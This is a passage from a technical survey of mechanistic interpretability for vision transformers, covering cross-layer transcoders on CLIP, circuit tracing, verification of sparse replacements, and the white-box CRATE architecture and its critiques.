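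Researchers can then calculate how strongly one feature drives another. Suppose "thin dark curve" is a feature in layer 5 that adds the direction (0.8, 0.6) to the token, and "spectacle frame" is a feature in layer 6 with encoder weights (1, −0.5). The dot product is 0.5, so each unit of the first feature raises the second by 0.5 on the same patch, and a curve of strength 3 contributes 1.5. Layer normalisation rescales this number from image to image, and attention adds indirect routes through other patches. As long as the second feature is active, ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so the contributions of all earlier parts of the model add up exactly to the feature's strength. The output of a GELU neuron can't be divided exactly in this way.

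A set of features and connections that accounts for some behaviour of the model is called a circuit.

### Cross-layer transcoders

If several layers write the same feature into the residual stream, each layer's transcoder has to learn its own copy. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can avoid this, because a feature detected in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, adapted the method from language models to CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. For each token, layer i has the code

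zᵢ = φ(xᵢEᵢ)

where xᵢ is the normalised token that enters the MLP block, Eᵢ is the layer's encoder matrix and φ sets most entries to zero. The CLT then rebuilds the output yⱼ of the MLP block in layer j from the codes of layers 1 to j:

ŷⱼ = z₁W₁→ⱼ + z₂W₂→ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼ→ⱼ

Each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix W, so 12 layers need 78 decoders. Training minimises

L = sum over layers of ‖ŷⱼ − yⱼ‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

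Chatzoudis and colleagues tried three versions of φ. ReLU-Top-k keeps the 128 largest positive entries, and Abs-Top-k keeps the 128 entries furthest from zero, with their signs. JumpReLU keeps every entry above a threshold learned for each feature, and is the only version that needs the penalty.

Each layer of the CLT has 12,288 features, 16 times as many as the numbers in a token. The CLT's matrices contain about 850 million weights, while the MLP blocks they imitate contain 57 million. If the CLT is easier to understand than the blocks, it is only because few of its features are active at once.

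The CLTs were trained on three image collections: CIFAR-100, COCO and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Averaged over layers, they rebuilt 85 to 95% of the variation in the MLP outputs, and the cosine similarity between rebuilt and real outputs was 0.92 to 0.97. They rebuilt more of the variation in ViT-B/16 than in ViT-B/32, possibly because each of ViT-B/16's smaller patches contains less to describe.

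Accuracy varies between layers, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, the ReLU-Top-k version reconstructed at least 96% of the variation in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 8 to 10. Gandelsman and colleagues found the largest second-order effects in roughly the same layers of a model of the same size, so the CLT may be least accurate where errors matter most.

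### Running CLIP with the replacements

Even if the CLT is accurate in every layer, the whole model may not work, because each layer receives the errors of the layers before it. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained the CLTs on activations from the original CLIP, but in the test they let the errors accumulate. The table shows how often CLIP then classified images correctly, in percent:

| Images, model and version of φ | Original | Class token only | Patches only | All tokens | All tokens, last five layers |
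|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, B/32, ReLU-Top-k | 80.42 | 80.86 | 68.74 | 68.90 | 80.44 |
| ImageNet-100, B/16, JumpReLU | 84.34 | 84.54 | 83.04 | 83.12 | 84.28 |
| ImageNet-100, B/16, Abs-Top-k | 84.34 | 83.28 | 73.06 | 70.78 | 83.34 |
| CIFAR-100, B/32, ReLU-Top-k | 61.65 | 61.74 | 51.12 | 51.12 | 62.08 |
| CIFAR-100, B/16, JumpReLU | 65.97 | 66.04 | 62.40 | 62.45 | 66.22 |

When the CLT replaced all 12 MLP blocks for the class token only, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly in most cases. When it replaced them for every token, ViT-B/32 lost more than ten percentage points on both ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, while ViT-B/16 with JumpReLU lost only 1.2 and 3.5 points, respectively. JumpReLU has no fixed limit on the number of active features, so part of its advantage may come from using more of them. Each dataset had its own CLT, so the results don't show how well a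 CLT works on other kinds of images.

When transcoders replaced every MLP block of ViT-B/32 for all tokens, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 68.90% with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 70.10% with separate transcoders. Chatzoudis and colleagues still prefer the CLT because it shows how much each earlier layer contributes.

The replacement is described as faithful for the class token and in late layers. But replacing the MLP blocks only for the class token leaves the original blocks running on every patch token, which in ViT-B/16 means 196 of 197 tokens. Anything the original blocks compute about features such as fur or wheels can still reach the class token through attention.

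This test may be easy to pass, because CLIP also lost little accuracy when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks' direct contributions to the class token with their averages. That was a milder intervention, though. A useful control would be to replace the class token's MLP outputs with their averages in every layer and measure how much better the CLT does.

Individual predictions can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, using the CLT for the class token changed accuracy by only 0.07 points, but the predicted class changed for 10.4% of images. Using it for the patches changed 15.0% of predictions when applied to the last five layers and 35.2% when applied to all layers.

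### What the layer scores measure

Because ŷⱼ is a sum, Chatzoudis and colleagues can score each layer's share of it. If cᵢ is the term from layer i, its score is

(cᵢ · ŷⱼ) / (ŷⱼ · ŷⱼ)

and the scores add up to 1. For example, if two layers contribute (3, 1) and (1, −1), the total is (4, 0) and the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. For patch tokens, most of the score came from the layer whose output the CLT was rebuilding. For the class token, it was spread over many earlier layers.

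To test the scores, they used the CLT for the last MLP block of ViT-B/32 and removed some of its terms. On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-scoring term lowered accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four gave 80.56%. This suggests that a few layers provide most of what the model needs to classify these images. On CIFAR-100, however, removing the top term lowered accuracy from 61.31% to 59.68%, and keeping only the top four was hardly better than that, at 59.96%. The test covers only the last layer, and removing randomly chosen terms as a comparison would have helped show how much the ranking matters.

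The scores also describe the CLT rather than CLIP. In CLIP, the MLP block in layer 12 receives the token as it is after that layer's attention, not the code of layer 3. The CLT may give layer 3 a high score because information from that layer is still in the token, or because something in layer 3 merely correlates with what layer 12 writes.

To show what a layer's code represents, Chatzoudis and colleagues looked for training images with similar codes instead of labelling individual features. For a picture of a surfer, the class token's codes in early layers matched images with similar colours and layouts, and its codes in the deepest layers matched other pictures of surfing. This method describes thousands of features together, so it doesn't show how CLIP gets from curves and colours to a surfboard. The CLT also leaves CLIP's attention heads as they are and doesn't explain why they move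 information from one patch to another.

### Circuits with hundreds of image tokens

Researchers trace a circuit by following individual features, which is difficult for images because they activate so many. With 128 active features per token, the 197 tokens of ViT-B/16 have 25,216 active features in each layer. Attention can connect any token to any other, so there could be more than 600 million connections between the active features of two neighbouring layers. Studies of language models usually avoid this problem by using short prompts.

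*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Yonsei University, NeurIPS 2025) makes the circuits small enough to read. It uses SAEs instead of transcoders and connects features in the residual stream after one layer directly to features after the next, skipping the attention and MLP blocks. It also averages each feature's activation over all tokens, so a feature appears once per layer instead of 197 times. Computing the connections for one image then takes seconds and is about 200 times faster than computing them token by token.

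The team trained SAEs on every layer of a standard ViT-B/16, a CLIP model and a DINOv2 model. To test whether people could understand the features, they mixed features with raw neurons (probably coordinates of the residual stream), 640 items per layer in total. Without knowing which items were features, they rated each one as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen students with no background in the field also rated them. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. Ratings were generally lower in the middle layers, where some features represented the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

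They then labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Early layers mostly had features for colours, lines and positions, and later layers had more features for objects. One early feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner lay within a single patch. A feature in a middle layer responded to the foreheads of various animals.

### From green and round to a Granny Smith apple

To measure how important the connection from feature u to feature d is, the Yonsei team multiplied three numbers:

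I(u → d) = (effect of d on the class score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u′)

The two effects are gradients, and u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. Suppose one more unit of "spectacle frame" raises the score by 2, one more unit of "thin dark curve" raises "spectacle frame" by 0.5, and the curve feature's activation is 3 units above its median. The connection then has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. Tracing started with the most important features in the last layer and moved back to the first, selecting in each earlier layer the features with the strongest connections to those selected in the layer after it.

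One circuit, with three features per layer, explains how ViT-B/16 recognised a Granny Smith apple. It contains features for green in layers 0 to 5 (numbered from 0), a feature for round shapes in layer 6, one for round fruit in layer 8 and one for Granny Smith apples in layer 9. In other circuits, colour contrasts combine into lines and lines into curves, much as in InceptionV1.

The team tested such circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs by keeping a circuit's features and setting all others to their medians. The faithfulness score is

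(score with the circuit − score with no features) / (full score − score with no features)

For ViT-B/16 it averaged 94.1%, compared with 61.4% for circuits made of raw neurons and 30.2% for random features. The figures for DINOv2 and CLIP were 85.1% and 82.3%. These are averages over many circuit sizes, up to the whole dictionary, so they don't measure the faithfulness of a circuit with only three features per layer.

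They also switched off a circuit's features in one layer and checked whether its features in later layers became weaker. The later features' activations fell by 54.5% on average in ViT-B/16, compared with 35.6% in random circuits. The connections are therefore better than chance, but the margin is much smaller than it was for faithfulness.

The Granny Smith circuit also has a gap between layers 8 and 9, where colour and shape should combine into a particular kind of apple. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that the SAE's reconstruction error appears to play a significant part there, so the apple feature depends partly on something the dictionary could not describe.

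Averaging over tokens removes other information that may matter. A photograph of a green apple and one of a red ball on green grass could both have high averages for "green" and "round". To tell them apart, the model has to detect whether the two properties occur in the same place, and a circuit of averages can't show how it does this. The connections also can't explain what attention or the MLP blocks do, because each connection is a gradient that only summarises their combined effect.

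### Removing the graffiti from a freight car

Even an incomplete circuit can help correct a model. Many of ImageNet's photographs of freight cars show graffiti, so a classifier can learn to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. In the circuit for one such photograph, the Yonsei team found that features for graffiti, containers and wheels led to a "freight car" feature. They then switched off the graffiti feature. They did the same for six other classes known to have this problem, for example switching off a eucalyptus feature for koalas and a bird-feeder feature for hummingbirds.

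They then measured how well the model could tell images of the real object from images that showed only the misleading feature. The average score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, a method that searches all the training images of a class, scored 0.917.

The edit is better evidence than a plausible circuit diagram because it changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction on new images. But the researchers already knew these classes had a problem, and a person chose which feature to remove. It is still unclear how often the circuits would reveal a misleading feature nobody was looking for.

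### Circuits in models that combine images and text

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, used transcoders to trace individual features in Gemma-3-4B, a language model that accepts images. Its image encoder, a vision transformer called SigLIP, divides a picture into 4,096 patches and reduces them to 256 tokens for the 34-layer language model. The team trained a transcoder for every MLP block in the language model and included each transcoder's error as a separate part of the circuit. They calculated the connections with the attention weights fixed at their values for the given prompt.

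In one experiment, researchers showed the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the features for Mars in the middle layers and activated features found with a picture of Earth. Features in later layers and the model's answer then changed to Earth. They also examined why the model counted five fingers on a six-fingered hand, and found that strong features for "hand" activated features for "five" and outweighed those for counting.

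These circuits start after the vision transformer, SigLIP, has finished, so Yang and colleagues used attention rollout to see what SigLIP contributed. The rollout maps sometimes failed to highlight the relevant region. Computing the activations needed to interpret about 1,000 features in a single circuit took 20 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and people then had to group the features by hand. The researchers therefore offer case studies but no overall measure of how often their circuits are right.

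### Proving that a replacement stays close

A circuit found in a replacement explains the original model only if the two work the same way. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ladner and Althoff, examines whether this holds for language models, where researchers usually test SAEs and transcoders only on ordinary inputs.

They first rephrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either list, so identical lists would score 1. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the score in the worst layer of GPT-2 was 0.70 for transcoders and 0.27 for SAEs. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.05, or about 11 and 2 shared features out of 20. In Gemma 2 2B, however, transcoders were less stable than SAEs.

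Some of this instability comes from the model itself. In 21% of cases, replacing a single word also changed the model's prediction of the next word, so even a perfect sparse replacement would have to change too. In the paper's main example, features related to biology disappear from a request to culture a sample. Ladner and Althoff found this case by searching through mixtures of the activations that different synonyms produce, which may not match any real sentence.

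They then looked for guarantees. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to an MLP block on a set of inputs if

|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ

in every coordinate, for every input h in the set. Testing a few thousand inputs can't establish this, because the largest error may lie between them. Their algorithm instead calculates limits on what the block and the transcoder can output anywhere in the set. They proved that it is sound, which means that if it confirms a limit δ, no input in the set can exceed it. It may still fail to confirm a limit that is true, because it overestimates the possible errors.

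The proof assumes that the set is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of the token. It also covers only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's set from activations sampled there, without proving that all relevant inputs would fall inside it after passing through the earlier layers. To verify a whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls within the next layer's box. The boxes they can currently handle are too small for this, by a factor of five in one GPT-2 layer.

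In GPT-2, the gap between the model and its replacements grew in later layers and was generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a computation, than for SAEs, which reconstruct activations. Retraining one SAE lowered the provable limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay on the list. An SAE can thus come much closer to the model's activations without giving a much more stable explanation.

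The same kind of proof should be possible for a transcoder in a ViT, using a box around the activations from slightly altered photographs. But a small δ would show only that the outputs are similar, not that the model uses the transcoder's features, because two different dictionaries can produce nearly the same output.

### Scoring transcoders against known features

Testing whether a method finds the right features requires a model whose features are already known. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) presents a small language model built for this purpose and trained on simple children's stories. Each of its five MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the output for each token. The output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure that SAEs and transcoders assume.

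Most of these neurons are also easy to understand. A language model described each of 100 neurons and used the description to predict which new examples would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP block, giving both the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. For each neuron, they looked for the learned feature whose output direction was most similar to the neuron's own:

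| Method | Variation missed | Average cosine similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 3.8% | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |

The transcoder did better than the SAE, although its task should have been harder. It had to predict the block's output from the block's input, while the SAE received the output it had to rebuild. But the SAE can use any set of directions that rebuilds the outputs well, whereas the transcoder's features must also become active for the right inputs, which rules out many wrong solutions. The transcoder also did better with different numbers of active features and other types of sparsity.

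Still, a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, while random directions would score about 0.24. The transcoder reproduced 99% of the variation in the block's output, yet its features often differed considerably from the neurons that produced that output. The CLTs for CLIP reproduced at most 95%, and nobody knows the right number of features. High reconstruction scores are therefore weak evidence that a CLT has found the features CLIP uses.

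Korznikov and colleagues also used the same model to test superposition directly. They trained an ordinary MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block with 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller block combined about 150 neurons from the sparse block, and one responded to body parts, expressions of time and other unrelated things. This shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons. It doesn't refute Cammarata's account of ordinary training, because the small block had to copy a larger one that already existed.

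The Sparse Transformer is tiny and uses only 256 numbers to represent each token. Its features represent things like loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story, which may be easier to recover than the features of a ViT. To run the same test on images, researchers would have to design a vision transformer with known, understandable parts before training it.

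## A transformer derived from an objective: CRATE

CRATE, short for Coding RAte reduction TransformEr, is a network that Yu and colleagues call a white box. Its stated objective is sparse rate reduction, a quantity that a good set of tokens should maximise, and each block takes one approximate step towards increasing it. CRATE resembles a ViT, with patches, a class token and attention heads, but it replaces the MLP block with one step of a known sparse-coding algorithm. It therefore has built in the sparse coding that SAEs add to a finished model.

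### Measuring tokens in bits

The objective uses the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits per token it takes to store a set of tokens to within a chosen error ε. Let Z be a table with one column for each of N tokens, each column holding d numbers. If the tokens come from a single Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the estimate is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d / Nε²) ZZᵀ)

The determinant grows with the volume the tokens fill. For example, with two tokens of two numbers each and ε = 0.1, d / Nε² is 100. If the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the determinant is 101 × 101 and the rate is 6.7 bits. If both tokens are (1, 0), the determinant is 201 × 1 and the rate is 3.8 bits.

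Patches of a photograph show many different things, so Yu and colleagues assume that the tokens lie near several low-dimensional subspaces instead of forming one cloud. Subspace k has a basis Uₖ of p perpendicular directions, and UₖᵀZ holds the tokens' coordinates within it. The cost of storing the tokens subspace by subspace is

Rᶜ(Z) = R(U₁ᵀZ) + R(U₂ᵀZ) + … + R(U_KᵀZ)

with p in place of d in each rate. Sparse rate reduction is then

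R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

where ‖Z‖₀ counts the entries of Z that aren't zero. A high R(Z) means that the tokens are spread out, which rules out mapping every patch to the same vector. A low Rᶜ(Z) means that they are compact within each subspace. Rotating the tokens together with their subspaces changes neither rate, so the rates alone give no coordinate a special role. The count of non-zero entries does, because it is lowest when each token needs only a few coordinates.

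### Attention as a compression step

The attention block is meant to lower Rᶜ by gradient descent, which means calculating the slope of Rᶜ and taking a small step downhill. The slope is

∇Rᶜ = γ · sum over k of UₖUₖᵀZ(I + γMₖ)⁻¹

where γ = p / Nε², and Mₖ = (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) is the table of dot products between all pairs of tokens within subspace k.

Yu and colleagues simplify this in three ways. Inverting such a table for every subspace would be slow, so they replace the inverse with I − γMₖ, which is accurate when γMₖ is small. They then apply a softmax to Mₖ, so that each token is compressed mainly with the help of similar tokens. Finally, they assume that the subspaces are roughly perpendicular and together fill the space, in which case the sum of all UₖUₖᵀZ is about Z itself. A step of size κ turns Z into

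(1 − κγ)Z + κγ² · sum over k of UₖUₖᵀZ · softmax(Mₖ)

The second part is an attention block with one head per subspace. A ViT head has separate matrices for queries, keys and values, but CRATE uses UₖᵀZ for all three. The implemented network replaces (1 − κγ)Z with Z in the first part, which makes it an ordinary residual connection.

A similar formula estimates a clean token from a noisy one. If the clean token lies on one of several subspaces and the random noise has variance σ², the best guess is roughly a weighted sum of the noisy token's projections onto the subspaces. The weights are a softmax of the projections' squared lengths divided by 2σ². For example, suppose "fur" and "snow" are perpendicular axes, σ² is 0.5, and the noisy token is (2, 0.5). The squared lengths are 4 and 0.25, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the cleaned token is (1.95, 0.01), which is almost entirely fur. This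 formula weights subspaces for a single token, while CRATE's heads weight tokens and add up the results from the subspaces without weighting them.

### Sparse coding in place of the MLP

The second block should make the tokens sparse while keeping them spread out. The slope of R(Z) again contains an expensive inverse, so Yu and colleagues switch to an easier problem. They assume a square dictionary D with perpendicular columns of length 1 and look for a sparse code a such that Da is close to the token z. Such a D only rotates or reflects, so the code has the same coding rate as the token, and only its sparsity remains to be improved. As in many SAEs, an L1 penalty replaces the count of non-zero entries:

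minimise ‖z − Da‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d), with no entry of a below zero

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves such problems by repeating one step. It moves the code in the direction that reduces the error, subtracts a constant from every entry and sets negative entries to zero. Each CRATE layer takes this step once, starting from the token itself:

ISTA(z) = ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(z − Dz) − ηλ)

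Here η is the step size and ηλ is the threshold. If D is the identity matrix, the middle term is zero. With a threshold of 0.1 and z = (0.9, 0.05, −0.3), subtracting the threshold gives (0.8, −0.05, −0.4), and the ReLU then gives (0.8, 0, 0). The large entry shrinks slightly, and the small and negative entries become zero.

With any other dictionary, a single step moves the token only part of the way to its code. Suppose D swaps the first two coordinates. The same token's code before thresholding is then (0.05, 0.9, −0.3). With η = 0.1 and the same threshold, the block outputs (0.715, 0.035, 0), which is still closer to the old token than to the code. Yu and colleagues set both η and λ to 0.1, so their threshold was only 0.01.

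The ISTA block has an eighth as many weights as a ViT's MLP block. Its ReLU acts on the whole token, so the block replaces the token instead of adding to it. CRATE therefore has no residual stream in the strict sense, and one can't split its final class token into a sum of contributions the way Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP.

The derivation is looser here than for attention. In the published code, D is an ordinary trainable matrix, and nothing keeps its columns perpendicular. Yu and colleagues also concede that the link between the original goal and the sparse-coding problem is heuristic. They give a stricter derivation, which assumes that all tokens are perpendicular to each other, but the slightly different block it produces lowered CRATE-B's ImageNet accuracy from 70.8% to 68.6%.

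### Layer measurements and accuracy

Each block has a stated purpose, so one can test whether the block fulfils it. Yu and colleagues passed 1,000 ImageNet photographs through a trained CRATE-Small and measured Rᶜ after each attention block and the share of non-zero entries after each ISTA block. Both measures fell from layer to layer in most cases. The share of non-zero entries rose in the last layer, which they attribute to the classification head. An untrained network did not effectively reduce either measure. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book that restates the derivation, describes the decrease more strongly, as consistent in every layer.

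However, these measurements compare the output of one attention block with the output of the next, so the ISTA block in between could be responsible for the drop in Rᶜ.

CRATE's accuracy on ImageNet is somewhat below that of ViTs trained in the same way:

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-T | 6.09 million | 66.7% |
| CRATE-S | 13.12 million | 69.2% |
| CRATE-B | 22.80 million | 70.8% |
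| CRATE-L | 77.64 million | 71.3% |
| ViT-T | 5.72 million | 71.5% |
| ViT-S | 22.05 million | 72.4% |

CRATE-B is only 1.6 points behind ViT-S, which has about as many parameters. But CRATE improves little with size. CRATE-L has more than three times as many parameters as CRATE-B but is only half a point better, which leaves it just behind the smallest ViT. After fine-tuning on smaller datasets, CRATE-B and ViT-S were close on CIFAR-100 (82.7% and 83.2%) and flowers (88.7% and 88.5%), but CRATE-B did worse on pets (85.3% and 88.6%).

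### Attention maps that outline objects

ViTs trained on class labels tend to have untidy attention maps, while the maps of ViTs trained without labels by DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, often outline objects clearly. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* found that CRATE's maps also outline objects, even when it is trained only on class labels. The paper turns attention maps into masks and compares them with the true outlines of objects in PASCAL VOC. The score is the area where the mask and the object overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged and given as a percentage. The "/8" means the patches are 8 by 8 pixels.

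| Model | Training | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-S/8 | Class labels | 23.9 |
| CRATE-B/8 | Class labels | 23.6 |
| ViT-S/8 | Class labels | 14.1 |
| ViT-B/8 | Class labels | 19.2 |
| ViT-S/8 | DINO | 27.0 |
| ViT-B/8 | DINO | 27.3 |

Different heads also seemed to pick out different parts of an object. Yu, Chu and colleagues attribute the clean maps largely to the shared matrix for queries, keys and values. This is plausible because a shared matrix makes a token attend most to tokens that resemble it within the head's subspace, and patches of the same object often resemble each other. But a clean outline, like any attention map, shows only where the class token gets its information.

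### A larger dictionary: CRATE-α

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, suspected that the ISTA block was holding CRATE back because its dictionary has only as many entries as a token has numbers. Their version, CRATE-α, changes the block in three ways. They tested the changes one after another on a Base model with 32-pixel patches, which they first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection:

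| Sparse-coding block | Formula for the output | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | ISTA(z) | 68.5% |
| Four times as many dictionary entries, two ISTA steps | Da | 73.8% |
| Separate dictionary for the output | D̂a | 75.8% |
| Residual connection | z + D̂a | 76.5% |

The code a now starts at zero, and the two steps are

a₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀz − ηλ)

a₂ = ReLU(a₁ + ηDᵀ(z − Da₁) − ηλ)

The final block is close to an ordinary MLP block. The first step multiplies the token by a wide matrix and applies a nonlinearity, as W_in and GELU do, and D̂ corresponds to W_out. The second step is what remains of sparse coding. It corrects the code for overlaps between dictionary entries, much as the SAE's encoder did for fur and snow.

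The larger dictionary brought most of the gain and fits the theory of sparse coding. The other two changes weaken the link to the objective. Once D̂ is free, the output no longer has to resemble the token that the code describes. With a residual connection, the block adds to the token instead of making it sparse. But Yang, Li and colleagues maintain that CRATE-α is still mathematically interpretable.

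CRATE-α scales much better than CRATE. With 8-pixel patches, the Base model reached 83.2% and the Large model 85.1%, compared with 79.5% for the best earlier CRATE. With 16-pixel patches, the Base model reached 81.2%, below the 84.0% that Yang, Li and colleagues cite for ViT-B/16. They also tested how well the MaskCut method could find and outline objects using the models' tokens. On a scale up to 100, CRATE-α-L/8 scored 1.4, CRATE-B/8 1.0 and a ViT-B/8 trained on labels 0.4. They had hoped for this ranking, but all three scores are very low.

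### The missing term in the gradient

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, showed that the attention step, as derived for CRATE, raises Rᶜ instead of lowering it. Their argument starts from the fact that Rᶜ is half the sum of log(x) over a set of numbers x, the eigenvalues of the tables I + γMₖ. None of these numbers is below 1, and lowering Rᶜ means making them smaller. Near x = 1,

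log(x) ≈ (x − 1) − ½(x − 1)²

Replacing the inverse with I − γMₖ has the same effect as using this approximation. The first term, x − 1, produces the factor (1 − κγ), which shrinks every token slightly. The second term, −½(x − 1)², produces the attention part. Since CRATE uses Z instead of (1 − κγ)Z, only the second term is left. But that term decreases as x moves away from 1, so a step that lowers it increases both x and log(x).

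The table shows one downhill step of size 0.1 from two starting points, depending on which function supplies the slope:

| Function | x, starting at 1.5 | log(x), starting at 0.405 | x, starting at 3 | log(x), starting at 1.099 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(x) itself | 1.43 | 0.360 | 2.97 | 1.087 |
| Both terms | 1.45 | 0.372 | 3.10 | 1.131 |
| Second term only | 1.55 | 0.438 | 3.20 | 1.163 |

Restoring the missing term helps at 1.5 but not at 3, because the approximation itself slopes the wrong way when x is above 2.

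Hu, Zou and Xu confirmed this with 12 layers that contained only the attention step. They used random perpendicular subspaces and 196 random tokens of 384 numbers each. Every layer increased Rᶜ, measured on the same subspaces. Rᶜ also rose when they kept both terms of the approximation, but it fell when they used the exact gradient.

### A free matrix in place of a derived one

The experiment with random tokens used the attention step as derived, in which each head's output passes through the same Uₖ as its input. The CRATE that Yu and colleagues trained uses a free matrix W for the output instead, a change they say they made to simplify the implementation. W could in principle learn to reverse the sign of the step, so the experiment doesn't show what attention does in a trained CRATE. But a free W also breaks the derivation, because a head's output no longer has to lie in the subspace onto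 which the head projects its input. When Yu and colleagues put the derived matrix back, CRATE-B's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.8% to 63.3%.

Hu, Zou and Xu trained several versions of the smallest model on CIFAR-10, and some of them on CIFAR-100:

| Output matrix of the attention block | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| As derived | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| As derived, with the sign reversed | 81.52% | 55.11% |
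| Fixed random matrix | 80.73% | – |
| Identity matrix | 83.18% | – |
| Derived matrix, transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| Free matrix W | 86.67% | 62.40% |

Reversing the sign makes the step lower Rᶜ, as intended, and improves accuracy, which is some evidence that the objective is useful. But a fixed random matrix also outperforms the derived one, and transposing the derived matrix, which the theory does not justify, works better than correcting its sign. CRATE's accuracy is therefore little evidence for the derivation, though it does support the architecture.

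### The whole objective during training

Even if one step works against the objective, the layer as a whole might still improve it. Hu, Zou and Xu measured λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ(Z) − R(Z), which is sparse rate reduction with its sign reversed, so lower is better. They measured it at every layer of four versions of CRATE, before and during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the untrained networks, including the version whose attention step raises Rᶜ, the measure fell almost steadily over the first 9 of 12 layers and then rose. They suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA block does much of the compressing.

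As training went on, the measure rose at every layer, with a rare exception in the last few layers of one version. The paper suggests that an untrained network compresses too much and loses useful information, which training then restores. A simpler reason also helps to explain the rise: training minimises only the ordinary classification loss. Sparse rate reduction determines the form of the layers but is not part of that loss, so nothing in training rewards a low value.

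This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that training improves both compression and sparsity. Both findings could be right if training also reduces the overall spread R(Z), which Yu and colleagues did not plot. The two groups also used different datasets.

The measure correlates with how well a finished model generalises. Across 64 models with different settings, those with a lower value tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.45 for the narrower models and 0.41 for the wider ones, higher than for any of the 22 other measures tested. Adding the measure to the training loss raised CRATE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 86.67% to 86.79%.

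*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) starts with a transformer instead of deriving one from an objective, and adds training constraints that push each layer to reduce the loss further. Every layer then has a measurable purpose, but only that of bringing the output closer to the right answer, which explains less about the tokens than compression or sparsity would.

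### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work changes the attention step. The Token Statistics Transformer of 2024 derived attention whose compute grows linearly with the number of tokens. *Structured Token Statistics Transformer* (2026) builds on it with tighter bounds on the coding rate. *PRISM* (2026) derives a transformer from coding rate reduction as a way of separating signal from noise. *Towards White-Box Deep Wireless Sensing* (2025) applies CRATE's approach to radio signals.

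The successor to CRATE most relevant to explaining MLP blocks removes the second block's weights. In *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the spread term R(Z) out of the layers and into the training loss. They used LeJEPA, a method that trains without labels and pushes the vectors of different images to spread evenly in all directions. They proved that, for a fixed total variance, an even spread also maximises R(Z). Each layer then only has to compress and sparsify, and the sparsifying step becomes a ReLU with a threshold and no dictionary.

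They trained the new model and CRATE in the same way and tested both with linear probes. At Base size, the new model reached 88.88% on CIFAR-10 with 14.4 million parameters, while CRATE reached 89.18% with 21.4 million. Wang and colleagues' 2025 attention-only transformer, derived from denoising, reached 84.20% at the same size as the new model. The new model's layers also keep a factor that shrinks the token, like the one CRATE dropped. But the experiments compare accuracy, size and training loss, so they don't show whether each attention step now lowers Rᶜ.

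Bai and colleagues then replaced every MLP block in a standard ViT with a ReLU. They started from pretrained weights and trained the model on both the true labels and the predictions of a ViT-Tiny. ViT-Small shrank from 21.4 to 7.2 million parameters, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 93.58% to 93.67%. ViT-Tiny lost 0.82 percentage points. So a ViT can sort small pictures into ten classes without MLP blocks, the part of the network that is hardest to explain. It may be less accurate on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The retrained attention blocks may also now do some of what the MLP blocks did, so the experiment doesn't explain what the MLP blocks of an ordinary ViT compute.

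### What the dictionary entries mean

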